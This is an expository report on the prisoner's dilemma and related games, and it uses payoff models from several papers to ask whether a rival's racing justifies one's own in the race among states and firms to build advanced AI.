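# The prisoner's dilemma in races, and whether others' defection justifies one's own

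## The prisoner's dilemma and the games confused with it

The prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each of two parties does better by working against the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Since 1950, economists, philosophers and political scientists have used it to think about arms races, overgrazed pastures and the funding of public goods. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to describe the race among companies and states to build more powerful AI systems.

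People who press ahead in a race often defend themselves by saying that a rival has already done so, might do so, or would do so whatever anyone else did. The strength of this defence depends first on the payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma is easily confused with several other games that resemble it but differ in what a player should do.

### A worked example

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome from one player's point of view. Here each player can either cooperate or defect. Cooperating means holding back, which both players would prefer that they both do, and defecting means pressing ahead for one's own advantage. These terms don't imply moral approval or disapproval, so two firms that keep to a price-fixing deal are cooperating in this sense.

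The two players, Row and Column, each choose once, at the same time, and neither can bind the other to a choice. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects alone (here 5). R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate (3), and P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect (1). S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates alone (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

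If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so Row should defect. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Row should again defect. A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the other does. Defection is Row's best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant choice, meaning the best response to everything the other might do. Column faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when both could have got 3 by cooperating.

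Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. This makes an equilibrium stable, but not necessarily good for the players. If both are defecting, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. Nor is the outcome in which only one player defects, because the other could go from 0 to 1 by defecting too.

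To reason this way, each player need only know their own payoffs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025). Row does not have to guess what Column will do, distrust Column, or wonder whether Column is rational. Even if Column promised to cooperate and Row believed it, Row would still do best by defecting. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, written for students of international politics, makes the point in terms of trust by saying that a player who expects the other to cooperate has, if anything, an opportunity to gain by defecting.

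### Flood, Dresher and Tucker

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that had recruited mathematicians to work on military strategy. They wanted to know whether real people end up at a Nash equilibrium, so they picked a hard case in which equilibrium play earns much less than cooperation. Two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, played it a hundred times in a row.

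Roth (1993) reports in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that the stakes were in pennies. When both players cooperated, Player 1 earned half a penny and Player 2 earned one penny. When both defected, Player 1 earned nothing and Player 2 earned half a penny. When only one defected, the defector earned one penny if it was Player 1 or two if it was Player 2, and the cooperator lost a penny. The payoffs favour Player 2, but each player's payoffs follow the order T > R > P > S.

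If both men had defected in all hundred rounds, Player 1 would have earned nothing and Player 2 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Player 1 would have earned 50 cents and Player 2 a dollar. They earned 40 cents and 65 cents. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Player 1 cooperated 68 times and Player 2 78 times. Only one set of results fits both the counts and the earnings: 60 rounds of mutual cooperation, 14 of mutual defection, 18 in which Player 1 defected alone and 8 in which Player 2 did. Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Player 1 then defected in round 99, and both did in round 100.

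Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the prediction that people play the equilibrium. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, disagreed, arguing that the trial was really "one large multimove game" because each player could react to what the other had done before. He had a point, since the players were colleagues who could punish each other. Their sixty rounds of cooperation are weak evidence of what either would have done in a single round, which is the game in the matrix above.

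A few months later, Albert Tucker, Nash's teacher, made up the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's unpublished handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", to May 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Luce and Raiffa. In W. W. Norton's version of the story, the police hold two accomplices apart and offer each the same deal. Each serves one year if both keep quiet and five years if both talk. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other serves ten years.

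Modern tellings usually add that each prisoner cares far more about his own freedom than about his partner's welfare. Without this assumption, the story may not describe a prisoner's dilemma, because payoffs rank what the players want, all things considered, including loyalty or shame, rather than just years in prison. If betraying a cooperative partner troubled each player enough to take 3 off the temptation payoff in the earlier matrix, T would fall from 5 to 2 and the order would become R > T > P > S. The game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, although the prosecutor's offer would be the same. Likewise, counting money or missiles does not settle which game the players are in.

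### The same numbers in a different order

Three other games come from dealing out 5, 3, 1 and 0 differently.

In the assurance game, R is 5, T is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. It is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, and either can desert to catch a rabbit alone. If the other hunter stays at his post, a hunter gets 5 by staying and 3 by deserting. If the other deserts, he gets 0 by staying and 1 by deserting. There are two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both hunters prefer the first. Neither gains by deserting a partner who stays, so the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about whether the other will stay. W. W. Norton's primer gives the example of two states with troops massed on a shared border. Both would like to pull back and lower the risk of an accident, and neither wants to attack, but neither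 wants to be the only one to pull back.

Chicken takes its name from a contest between two drivers who speed towards each other, in which the first to swerve loses face. Swerving counts as cooperation, and the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, where P is the crash. If the other driver swerves, driving straight yields 5 rather than 3, and if the other driver holds course, swerving yields 1 rather than 0. In each of the two equilibria, one player defects and the other gives way, so the players prefer different equilibria. Writers on nuclear crises often model them as chicken, since each side wants the other to back down and neither wants war.

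In Deadlock, T is 5, P is 3, R is 1 and S is 0. Defection is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so both players defect. But each gets 3, more than the 1 each would get from mutual restraint. For example, two governments might each prefer that both have a new weapon than that neither does. Their race may look like a prisoner's dilemma to an onlooker, but a treaty to stop it would leave both worse off by their own preferences.

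| Game | Order of payoffs | Best response to a cooperator | Best response to a defector | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect (5 against 3) | Defect (1 against 0) | Both defect |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | Cooperate (5 against 3) | Defect (1 against 0) | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Defect (5 against 3) | Cooperate (1 against 0) | One defects, the other cooperates |
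| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defect (5 against 1) | Defect (3 against 0) | Both defect |

A player's best response depends on how T compares with R if the other player cooperates, and on how P compares with S if the other defects. How R compares with P does not affect what either player should do in a single round, but it determines whether two players who defect would both have done better by cooperating. It is also the only difference between a prisoner's dilemma, where R is higher than P, and a deadlock, where P is higher than R.

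### When the other's defection is a reason

"They are defecting, so I must" is an argument about the fourth column of the table. In a prisoner's dilemma, the conclusion is true but the premise is unnecessary, however natural the argument sounds, because defecting is the best response even when the other player cooperates. If the rival had cooperated, the same person would still have defected and received 5. The premise is also unnecessary in deadlock, where the speaker does not even want the mutual cooperation they seem to regret losing.

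In chicken the argument is simply wrong. There the other's defection is a reason to cooperate, since the alternative is the crash.

The remaining game, the assurance game, is the only one in which the argument works strategically. The rival's defection changes the best response from cooperation to defection, so a player who says "I would hold back if they did" is telling the truth. A useful question for anyone who uses this excuse is what they would do if the rival stopped. Someone who would stop too is describing an assurance game and lacks confidence in the other side. Someone who would carry on has a different reason for racing and should state it.

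The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are confused even in teaching material. Slides on international relations from MIT OpenCourseWare present the Cold War arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each superpower's best strategy was to keep building weapons, because neither could be sure the other was not building them. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by arming even if it is sure the other will not. Uncertainty about the other side explains arming only if a government would have held back had it been certain of the other's restraint, and that is an assurance game. The superpowers may or may not have been in a prisoner's dilemma, but the slides' explanation does not fit one.

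People may confuse other games with the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is better known. Guerra-Pujol (2013) writes in *The Parable of the Prisoners* that there are 78 possible two-person games and that the prisoner's dilemma has received the most attention from both scholars and laymen.

A single rivalry can also contain more than one game. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows this with nuclear weapons. Suppose building them costs 1, and a country that has them alone takes 2 from the other. Mutual restraint is then worth 0 to each country, arming alone 1, mutual arming −1 and being the only unarmed country −2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both are armed, each must decide whether to fire. Each can retaliate after an attack, though a first strike would weaken the other's reply. Suppose mutual restraint is now worth 0, striking alone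 −2, mutual strikes −4 and being struck without firing −5. This is an assurance game, because neither country wants to strike unless it expects the other to.

The first of those results depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for arming alone. Suppose a government fears being the only unarmed one as much as before but has no use for anything it could seize. Arming alone now gives it −1, the cost of arming, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint. Its best response to restraint is now restraint, but its best response to arming is still to arm. A greedy government and a fearful one would both build missiles when the rival is arming, so the missiles do not show which motive led to them.

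The two sides need not have the same motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which only one player has defection as a dominant choice. If Row has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and Column has the assurance payoffs, Row defects whatever Column does. Column would cooperate if Row did, but it knows Row will defect, so it defects as well. Each gets 1, whereas mutual cooperation would have given Row 3 and Column 5. If both claim that the other left them no choice, only Column is right, because Row would have defected anyway. An observer who sees only the two defections cannot tell which player is which.

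With more than two players, whether defection pays better than cooperation can depend on how many others defect. In a many-player prisoner's dilemma, defection pays better however many others cooperate. In a many-player assurance game, it pays better when most others defect and worse when most cooperate, and in many-player chicken the reverse holds. So even in an assurance game, the fact that somebody is defecting may not be enough to justify defecting oneself. It is enough where a single defector ruins everything, as when one polluter can spoil a lake, but it may not be where most of the benefit survives a few defectors.

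Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the race to build it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon call it a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. The choice matters because in a trust dilemma "if we don't build it, they will" could be a real reason to build it, though a credible mutual halt would remove that reason.

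### Might, has, and will regardless

This report has so far treated "they defect" as a settled fact. In practice, the excuse conflates three claims that need different evidence and support different conclusions.

The weakest justification is that the other *might* defect. In a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, the probability is irrelevant. In an assurance game, the better choice depends on it, and the mere possibility is not enough to justify defecting. If the payoffs measure how much better one outcome is than another, and not just their order, we can calculate the probability above which defecting is better. Let q be the chance that the other defects. Cooperating is then worth 5(1 − q) on average, and defecting 3(1 − q) + q, so defecting is better only when q is above two thirds. Other payoffs would move this threshold but not remove it, so a person who says "they might" needs to estimate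 whether q is above it. With the chicken payoffs the threshold is also two thirds, but the advice is reversed, and one should give way when q is above it.

If the rival has already defected in this game and can't reverse the move, its choice no longer has to be estimated, and the fourth column of the table applies directly. But people who say that the other *has* defected often mean that the rival defected last year, or on some other matter. That is evidence, possibly strong, about what the rival will do next, so it changes the estimated probability of defection without settling it. It also doesn't explain why the rival defected.

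The strongest claim is that the other *will defect whatever I do*. It combines a prediction that the rival will press ahead with a claim that my holding back would not change this. This independence is built into the matrix, because the players choose at the same moment and neither can react. Row can reason case by case, first with Column cooperating and then with Column defecting, only if Column's choice stays fixed while Row's varies. If Column instead waits and copies whatever Row does, Row is choosing between 3 and 1 and should cooperate, even though the payoffs are still T > R > P > S. The bare fact of a rival's defection therefore adds nothing to the case for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, but it matters a great deal whether the rival's choice depends on one's own.

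In chicken, a driver wins by convincing the other that nothing will make him swerve. A rival therefore has good reason to announce that it will never stop, so the announcement may be a tactic and poor evidence of what it would really do.

The easiest mistake to make is inferring that a player who has defected will defect regardless of what one does. In the assurance game, this mistake can keep both players worse off. Suppose each expects the other to defect, so both defect. Each can then truthfully report that the other has defected, which looks like proof that the other is to blame. If each concludes that the other would have defected in any case, both are mistaken, because either would have cooperated with a partner they trusted. They stay at 1 each when they could have 5 each.

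## How a race for a prize becomes a prisoner's dilemma

The payoffs in the games above were assumed. In a real race they depend on what the winner gains, how much speed improves the chance of winning, and what speed puts at risk. A small model with these three factors can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

### A race between two players

Two developers are racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to go carefully (cooperate) or fast (defect). The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets 0. Developers who choose the same speed are equally likely to win, while a fast developer beats a careful one with probability q. A careful winner causes no harm, but a fast winner causes a disaster with probability d. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses C, even if it was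 careful.

The four payoffs follow:

- If both are careful, each has an even chance of a safe prize, so R = 1/2.
- If both are fast, each still has an even chance of winning, but a disaster follows with probability d whoever wins, so P = (1 − d)/2 − dC.
- A developer that is fast alone wins with probability q and then risks a disaster, so T = q(1 − d) − qdC.
- A developer that is careful alone wins with probability 1 − q, but shares the cost if its fast rival wins and causes a disaster, so S = (1 − q) − qdC.

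Suppose that a fast developer beats a careful one nine times in ten (q = 0.9) and that a fast winner causes a disaster one time in ten (d = 0.1). Then T = 0.81 − 0.09C, R = 0.5, P = 0.45 − 0.1C and S = 0.1 − 0.09C. The payoffs now depend only on C, the harm from a disaster as a multiple of the prize.

| C | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.01 | Prisoner's dilemma |
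| 10 | −0.09 | 0.50 | −0.55 | −0.80 | Assurance game |
| 50 | −3.69 | 0.50 | −4.55 | −4.40 | Care is dominant |

Against a careful rival, a developer does better by being fast if 0.81 − 0.09C is more than 0.5, or C is below about 3.4. Against a fast rival, it does better by being fast if 0.45 − 0.1C is more than 0.1 − 0.09C, or C is below 35. So the race is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 3.4, and an assurance game when C is between about 3.4 and 35. Above 35, a developer does best by being careful even if its rival is not.

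Deadlock can't arise here, because mutual speed is always worth less than mutual care. Chicken can't arise either, whatever the values of q and d, because any loss large enough to make a developer choose care against a fast rival would also make it choose care against a careful one.

The thresholds are sensitive to the other two numbers. If a fast winner causes a disaster only one time in a hundred, the thresholds rise to about 43 and 395. If a fast developer beats a careful one only seven times in ten, they fall to about 1.9 and 5. So two people who agree on how terrible a disaster would be can still disagree about which game the developers are playing.

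### Why a racing rival is so much harder to resist

The upper threshold is about ten times the lower one because speed adds much less risk against a fast rival than against a careful one. Against a careful rival, speed raises the chance of a disaster from zero to 9%. Against a fast rival, the chance is already 9%, because the rival will probably win, and speed raises it only to 10%. Leaving C aside, speed raises the developer's payoff from 0.5 to 0.81 against a careful rival and from 0.1 to 0.45 against a fast one. Since the gain is slightly larger against a fast rival and the added risk is a ninth as large, a disaster must be about ten times as bad to deter the developer from speeding up.

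This gives the excuse "they are racing anyway" some force as an appeal to self-interest, since most of the danger is there whatever the speaker does. But both developers can use the excuse at once. Each can truthfully say that, with the other racing, its own speed adds one percentage point to the risk, although the risk would be zero if both were careful.

This effect grows stronger as speed becomes more decisive. If a fast developer beats a careful one 99 times in 100, the lower threshold is still only about 3.9, but the upper one is 440. If a careful developer can never beat a fast one, a developer adds no risk by racing once its rival is racing, so no potential loss, however large, will deter it.

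Abraham and colleagues build this extreme case into their model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which their paper's title calls a prisoner's dilemma. By AGI they mean AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military work. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to get AGI receives A and the other receives B. A baseline country beats an accelerating one with probability x, which is less than one half, and both countries incur an expected cost c if either accelerates.

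Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they call it a coordination game, and its payoffs have the order of an assurance game. Their title therefore describes one of the model's two cases. With x = 0.1 and A − B = 1, the cases divide at c = 0.4, which is the expected loss from a 10% chance of a disaster with a loss of 4. That loss of 4 is close to the 3.4 above.

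If its rival accelerates, however, a country loses c whichever programme it chooses, so c doesn't affect the choice. Accelerating is then always better, even if c stands for human extinction. This conclusion depends on the assumption that one accelerating country creates as much risk as two. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their model's limitations and note that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger.

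*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that the size of the loss from a catastrophe has no bearing on whether a state deploys AGI or delays, because the loss falls on all players alike and therefore cancels out. But a loss doesn't cancel just because everyone suffers it equally. In the two-player model above, both developers lose the same C, and a C of 10 still stops each from racing a careful rival. A loss cancels only when a player's own choice does not change the chance of suffering it. That may be true for a state that is sure its rival will deploy if it waits, but then the loss cancels because of that certainty about the rival.

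### Safety as a dial, and the danger of knowing too much

Real developers can give up some safety without giving up all of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal model of an AI race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and later models still start from it.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

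If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams, or full safety if that number is above 1. Take two teams with µ = 1 and full enmity. Both choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. Each has an even chance of winning, but they would have had the same chance with no risk of disaster if both had chosen full safety. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each team chooses how much safety to give up, rather than simply whether to cooperate or defect. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero. Adding teams raises it. With µ = 2 and full enmity, the risk is zero for two teams and 60% for five.

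The most surprising result is that risk can rise as teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows either's capability, one third when each knows only its own, and five twelfths, or about 42%, when each knows both.

A team that knows it is weak expects to win rarely, so it has little to lose by cutting corners. In this example, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. When both capabilities are public, the size of the leader's lead matters more. The second team can overtake if it sets its safety below the leader's by slightly more than the gap in capability, so the leader must lower its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile. At full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a team that leads by 0.2 wins with a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

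More knowledge does not always increase the risk. If enmity and µ are both 0.5, the risk is lowest, at 50%, when teams know nothing. It rises to 78% when each team knows only its own capability, but falls to 67% when everything is public.

This result seems to count against proposals for rival states to inspect each other's AI projects, but it concerns teams that learn how capable a rival is, while inspections are meant to show whether a rival is being careful. The model doesn't cover teams that promise to be careful and then check on each other. Still, an inspector who confirms that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit may also discover that it is only a month behind. The effect of hiding capabilities may also depend on whether teams can adjust their pace during the race. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities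 make restraint harder to sustain when two firms can do so.

### When one side is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) returns to a yes-or-no choice but lets one state start ahead. Two states each decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, the winner's advantage W, the harm C from losing control of the system, and how uncertain the contest is. If the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (W = 1), the equations reduce to those of the simple race above, so the same q and d give the same thresholds of 3.4 and 35.

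Roussel and colleagues model a riskier race, in which a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. They cite surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of comparably bad outcomes. In their main case, with equal capabilities, a racing state beats a pausing one about 82% of the time, and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing safely is worth 30% as much as winning, they fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If the uncertainty doubles while W stays at 1, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2, because speed then improves a state's odds much less.

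They sort the outcomes into four "worlds". Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. Trust is the assurance game. The fourth, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead, and there the leader pauses while the laggard races.

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but is broader, because it also covers cases where the leader races only because the laggard does. Subversion is more instructive for anyone who appeals to a rival's behaviour. Suppose the leader would win nine times in ten if both states chose the same speed, and that C is 2. If the laggard races, the leader's expected payoff is about 0.57 from pausing and 0.47 from racing, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 67% to 90% but also raise the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 15%. If the leader pauses, the laggard gets 0.18 by racing and 0.10 by pausing, so it races. The leader's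 best response is still to pause, even though it can truthfully say that its rival is racing and that its own restraint will not change this.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests in its subtitle that self-interest could bring about a moratorium, but its equations describe something weaker. Even when both states "pause", one of them eventually wins the prize, and they differ from racing states only in causing no catastrophe, so the pause is really a race run with full precautions. If a ban meant that nobody built superintelligence, there would be no winner to fear, and the payoffs could be quite different.

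### Which game are states playing?

Arguments that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma usually start from the fear of losing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. That year, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. If the prize is that large, a state is safe from its rival when it is the only one racing, but at the rival's mercy if it alone holds back.

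In the simple model, this fear lowers C. The prize of 1 is the difference between winning and losing, and C measures how much worse a disaster is than losing. A government that considers defeat by its rival as bad as extinction has a C of zero, however much it dreads extinction. With q = 0.9, it would race against a careful rival unless the chance that a fast winner causes a disaster was above 44%. So people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma may still think AI is dangerous, but believe that losing is nearly as bad as a disaster.

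Root (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma by a different route in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He models the United States and China in a single round in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, yet the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Defecting here means damaging the rival's programme as well as continuing one's own. Destabilising "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds cumulative dangers, such as misuse and AI systems that do not do what their makers intend. In his analysis too, the case for cooperation depends on how large the shared dangers are relative to the advantage of acting alone.

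In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept that states fear losing the race, but argue that this fear leads to an assurance game. They assume for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. A state with that priority would not want its rival to win, but it would also prefer to avoid a dangerous race if its rival was prepared to stay out. They identify three dangers in racing. A rival that expects to lose might attack data centres before the project is finished. The rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would make the system harder to control. And the winning state's citizens might lose their political freedoms, because whoever controlled the system could dominate them too.

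The race in *The Manhattan Trap* is not a prisoner's dilemma, even though the paper treats domination by a rival as equal to extinction, which puts C at zero. This is because cooperation in the paper means that neither state builds superintelligence, so neither can be dominated by a rival that has it. In the simple race, by contrast, two careful developers are still competing, and each loses half the time.

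Suppose a state gets 1 if it survives as an independent power and 0 if its rival dominates it or a disaster destroys it. If neither state builds, each gets 1. If building carries a 10% chance of disaster, a state that builds alone gets 0.9 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If both race, each gets 0.45. The order is R > T > P > S, an assurance game, for any risk of disaster above zero and below one. Katzke and Futerman do say that their analysis would hold even if states only mildly preferred mutual restraint.

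The weak point is the assumption that a state wants only to survive. Suppose its leaders also value dominance over the rival and score it at 1 + h instead of 1. Building alone is then worth 0.9(1 + h), which exceeds 1 when h is above about 0.11. At a 10% risk, then, a modest preference for dominance is enough to restore the prisoner's dilemma. If war and domestic upheaval raised the total risk of building alone to 30%, h would have to exceed about 0.43. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers can therefore raise the threshold considerably, but the third may not deter the people who decide, because officials who expect to control the system might see a concentration of power in their own hands as part of the prize.

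The physicist Arthur Compton took a more drastic view when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, which in the simple model is a very high C. Katzke and Futerman do not need states to share his view, because they argue that racing endangers a state's own survival. Roussel and colleagues do need C to be high, since some state still wins in their version of a pause.

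Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question the size of the prize. They doubt the usual assumption that some level of AI capability gives its owner complete dominance over anyone slightly behind. Dominance may require a very large lead, and large leads may be hard to keep because rivals can steal a leading model or train their own on its outputs. They placed leading AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means withstanding the most determined operations by well-resourced states. Military strength also depends on manufacturing weapons in large numbers, which better software may not speed up quickly. A state that believed it was about to lose could also resort to sabotage or missiles.

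The main objection to their argument is that AI systems that improve AI research might quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but answer that such rapid progress would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control, and a state cannot use a decisive advantage it does not control. That lowers the value of winning but does not remove it, and they call their considerations inconclusive.

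Even if the loser of a safe race gets only half as much as the winner, the thresholds in the simple model fall from 3.4 and 35 to about 1.2 and 17. The prospect of a much less severe disaster is then enough to make speed unattractive against a careful rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the effect of their arguments in a series of four matrices, whose numbers they mean only as rankings.

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S |
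|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning brings less advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the stag hunt described earlier. In the second row, making mutual racing worse deepens the dilemma, but racing is still dominant because P remains above S and T above R. The game changes only when T falls to the level of R and R then rises above T.

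These matrices lower only P to reflect the dangers of speed, but a state that races alone can also cause a disaster. In the simple model, the chance of disaster is 9% with one racer and 10% with two, so T should fall almost as much as P, which would strengthen their case. The rise in R is harder to defend because it reflects the benefits of active cooperation, such as joint safety research and agreed rules, which a state doesn't get just because its rival also holds back. They also decline to say whether a state should race if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

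By another argument, the race would be a deadlock. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that supporters of racing expect AGI to cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and want those benefits sooner. Suppose that arriving sooner makes a fast winner's prize worth 1.2 instead of 1, and that a disaster does no harm beyond the loss of the prize. The race is then worth 0.54 to each developer if both are fast, but only 0.5 if both are careful.

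All these payoffs depend on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the cost of losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern but doesn't measure C, which depends on how a government compares disaster with defeat. The White House still presented AI development as a race in July 2025, when it published an action plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

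Rival governments may also reach different answers. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and benefits in the same way, and acknowledge that the game would change if they didn't. Suppose one government puts C at 1 and the other at 10, with the other numbers as before. This is the mixed case described earlier, in which one player is in a prisoner's dilemma and the other in an assurance game, so both race. If the more worried government came to believe that a disaster would be three times as bad, raising its C from 10 to 30, it would still race. If the less worried government's C rose from 1 to 4, mutual care would become an equilibrium.

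## Races in which rivals respond, and races in which a rival will not stop

In the races above, each side chooses once and cannot react to the other. Real developers watch each other for years and can slow down, speed up or stop. A firm that slows down may lead its rival to slow down too, so restraint can benefit it in a race that would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. That benefit disappears if the rival will never stop. Economists have recently modelled both situations, and they seem to disagree about whether a more dangerous technology discourages racing.

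### Two firms that can change speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A firm that develops at speed g therefore keeps level with safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

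A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the level of safety, and then it can strike at any moment. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on that firm's distance above safety and never falls as the distance grows. The other firm's capability doesn't affect it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits but causes them no other loss.

A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's. Each firm's profit grows at rate α − β if both race and g(α − β) if both pace. By pacing together, each firm gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and avoids the hazard.

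The hazard may rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the safety line worth as much to the firms as the actual race. Both firms prefer pacing together to racing together if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β).

If the rival always races, its progress reduces the leader's profits at the same rate whatever the leader does, so slowing down lowers the leader's growth by (1 − g)α. The reduction is larger than when both slow down, because the leader no longer gains from a slower rival. The two cutoffs produce three regimes.

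| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Closest simple game |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Deadlock |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | Assurance game |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Care is dominant for a firm in the lead |

The comparison in the last column follows from the firms' preferences, though Fudenberg and Koh do not make it. In the lowest regime, both firms would rather race together than pace together, so neither is a victim of the other's racing. Everyone else may still be a victim, because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the losses to society.

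These results concern equilibria in which firms base their choices only on current capabilities and safety. In the middle regime, though, firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race if a rival does.

### The same rival, with two different futures

One of their examples falls in the middle regime. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. The leader's capability and safety are both at 0.2, and its rival's capability is at 0.1. If the leader slows to the safe pace while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time.

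Suppose the rival then keeps racing and the leader starts racing again. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit from this temporary slowdown, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout, so slowing down was a mistake, though it reduced the leader's payoff by only about 1.5%. If the rival instead settles at the safe pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown yields 0.3699 and was the right choice.

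In both cases the rival is racing when the leader has to decide, so the fact that it is racing can't tell the leader whether to race too. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, so its speed isn't a breach of cooperation. The leader needs to know what the rival will do once the two are level. If the leader can tell at once when the rival has caught up, a 17% chance that the rival will then settle is enough to make slowing down worthwhile.

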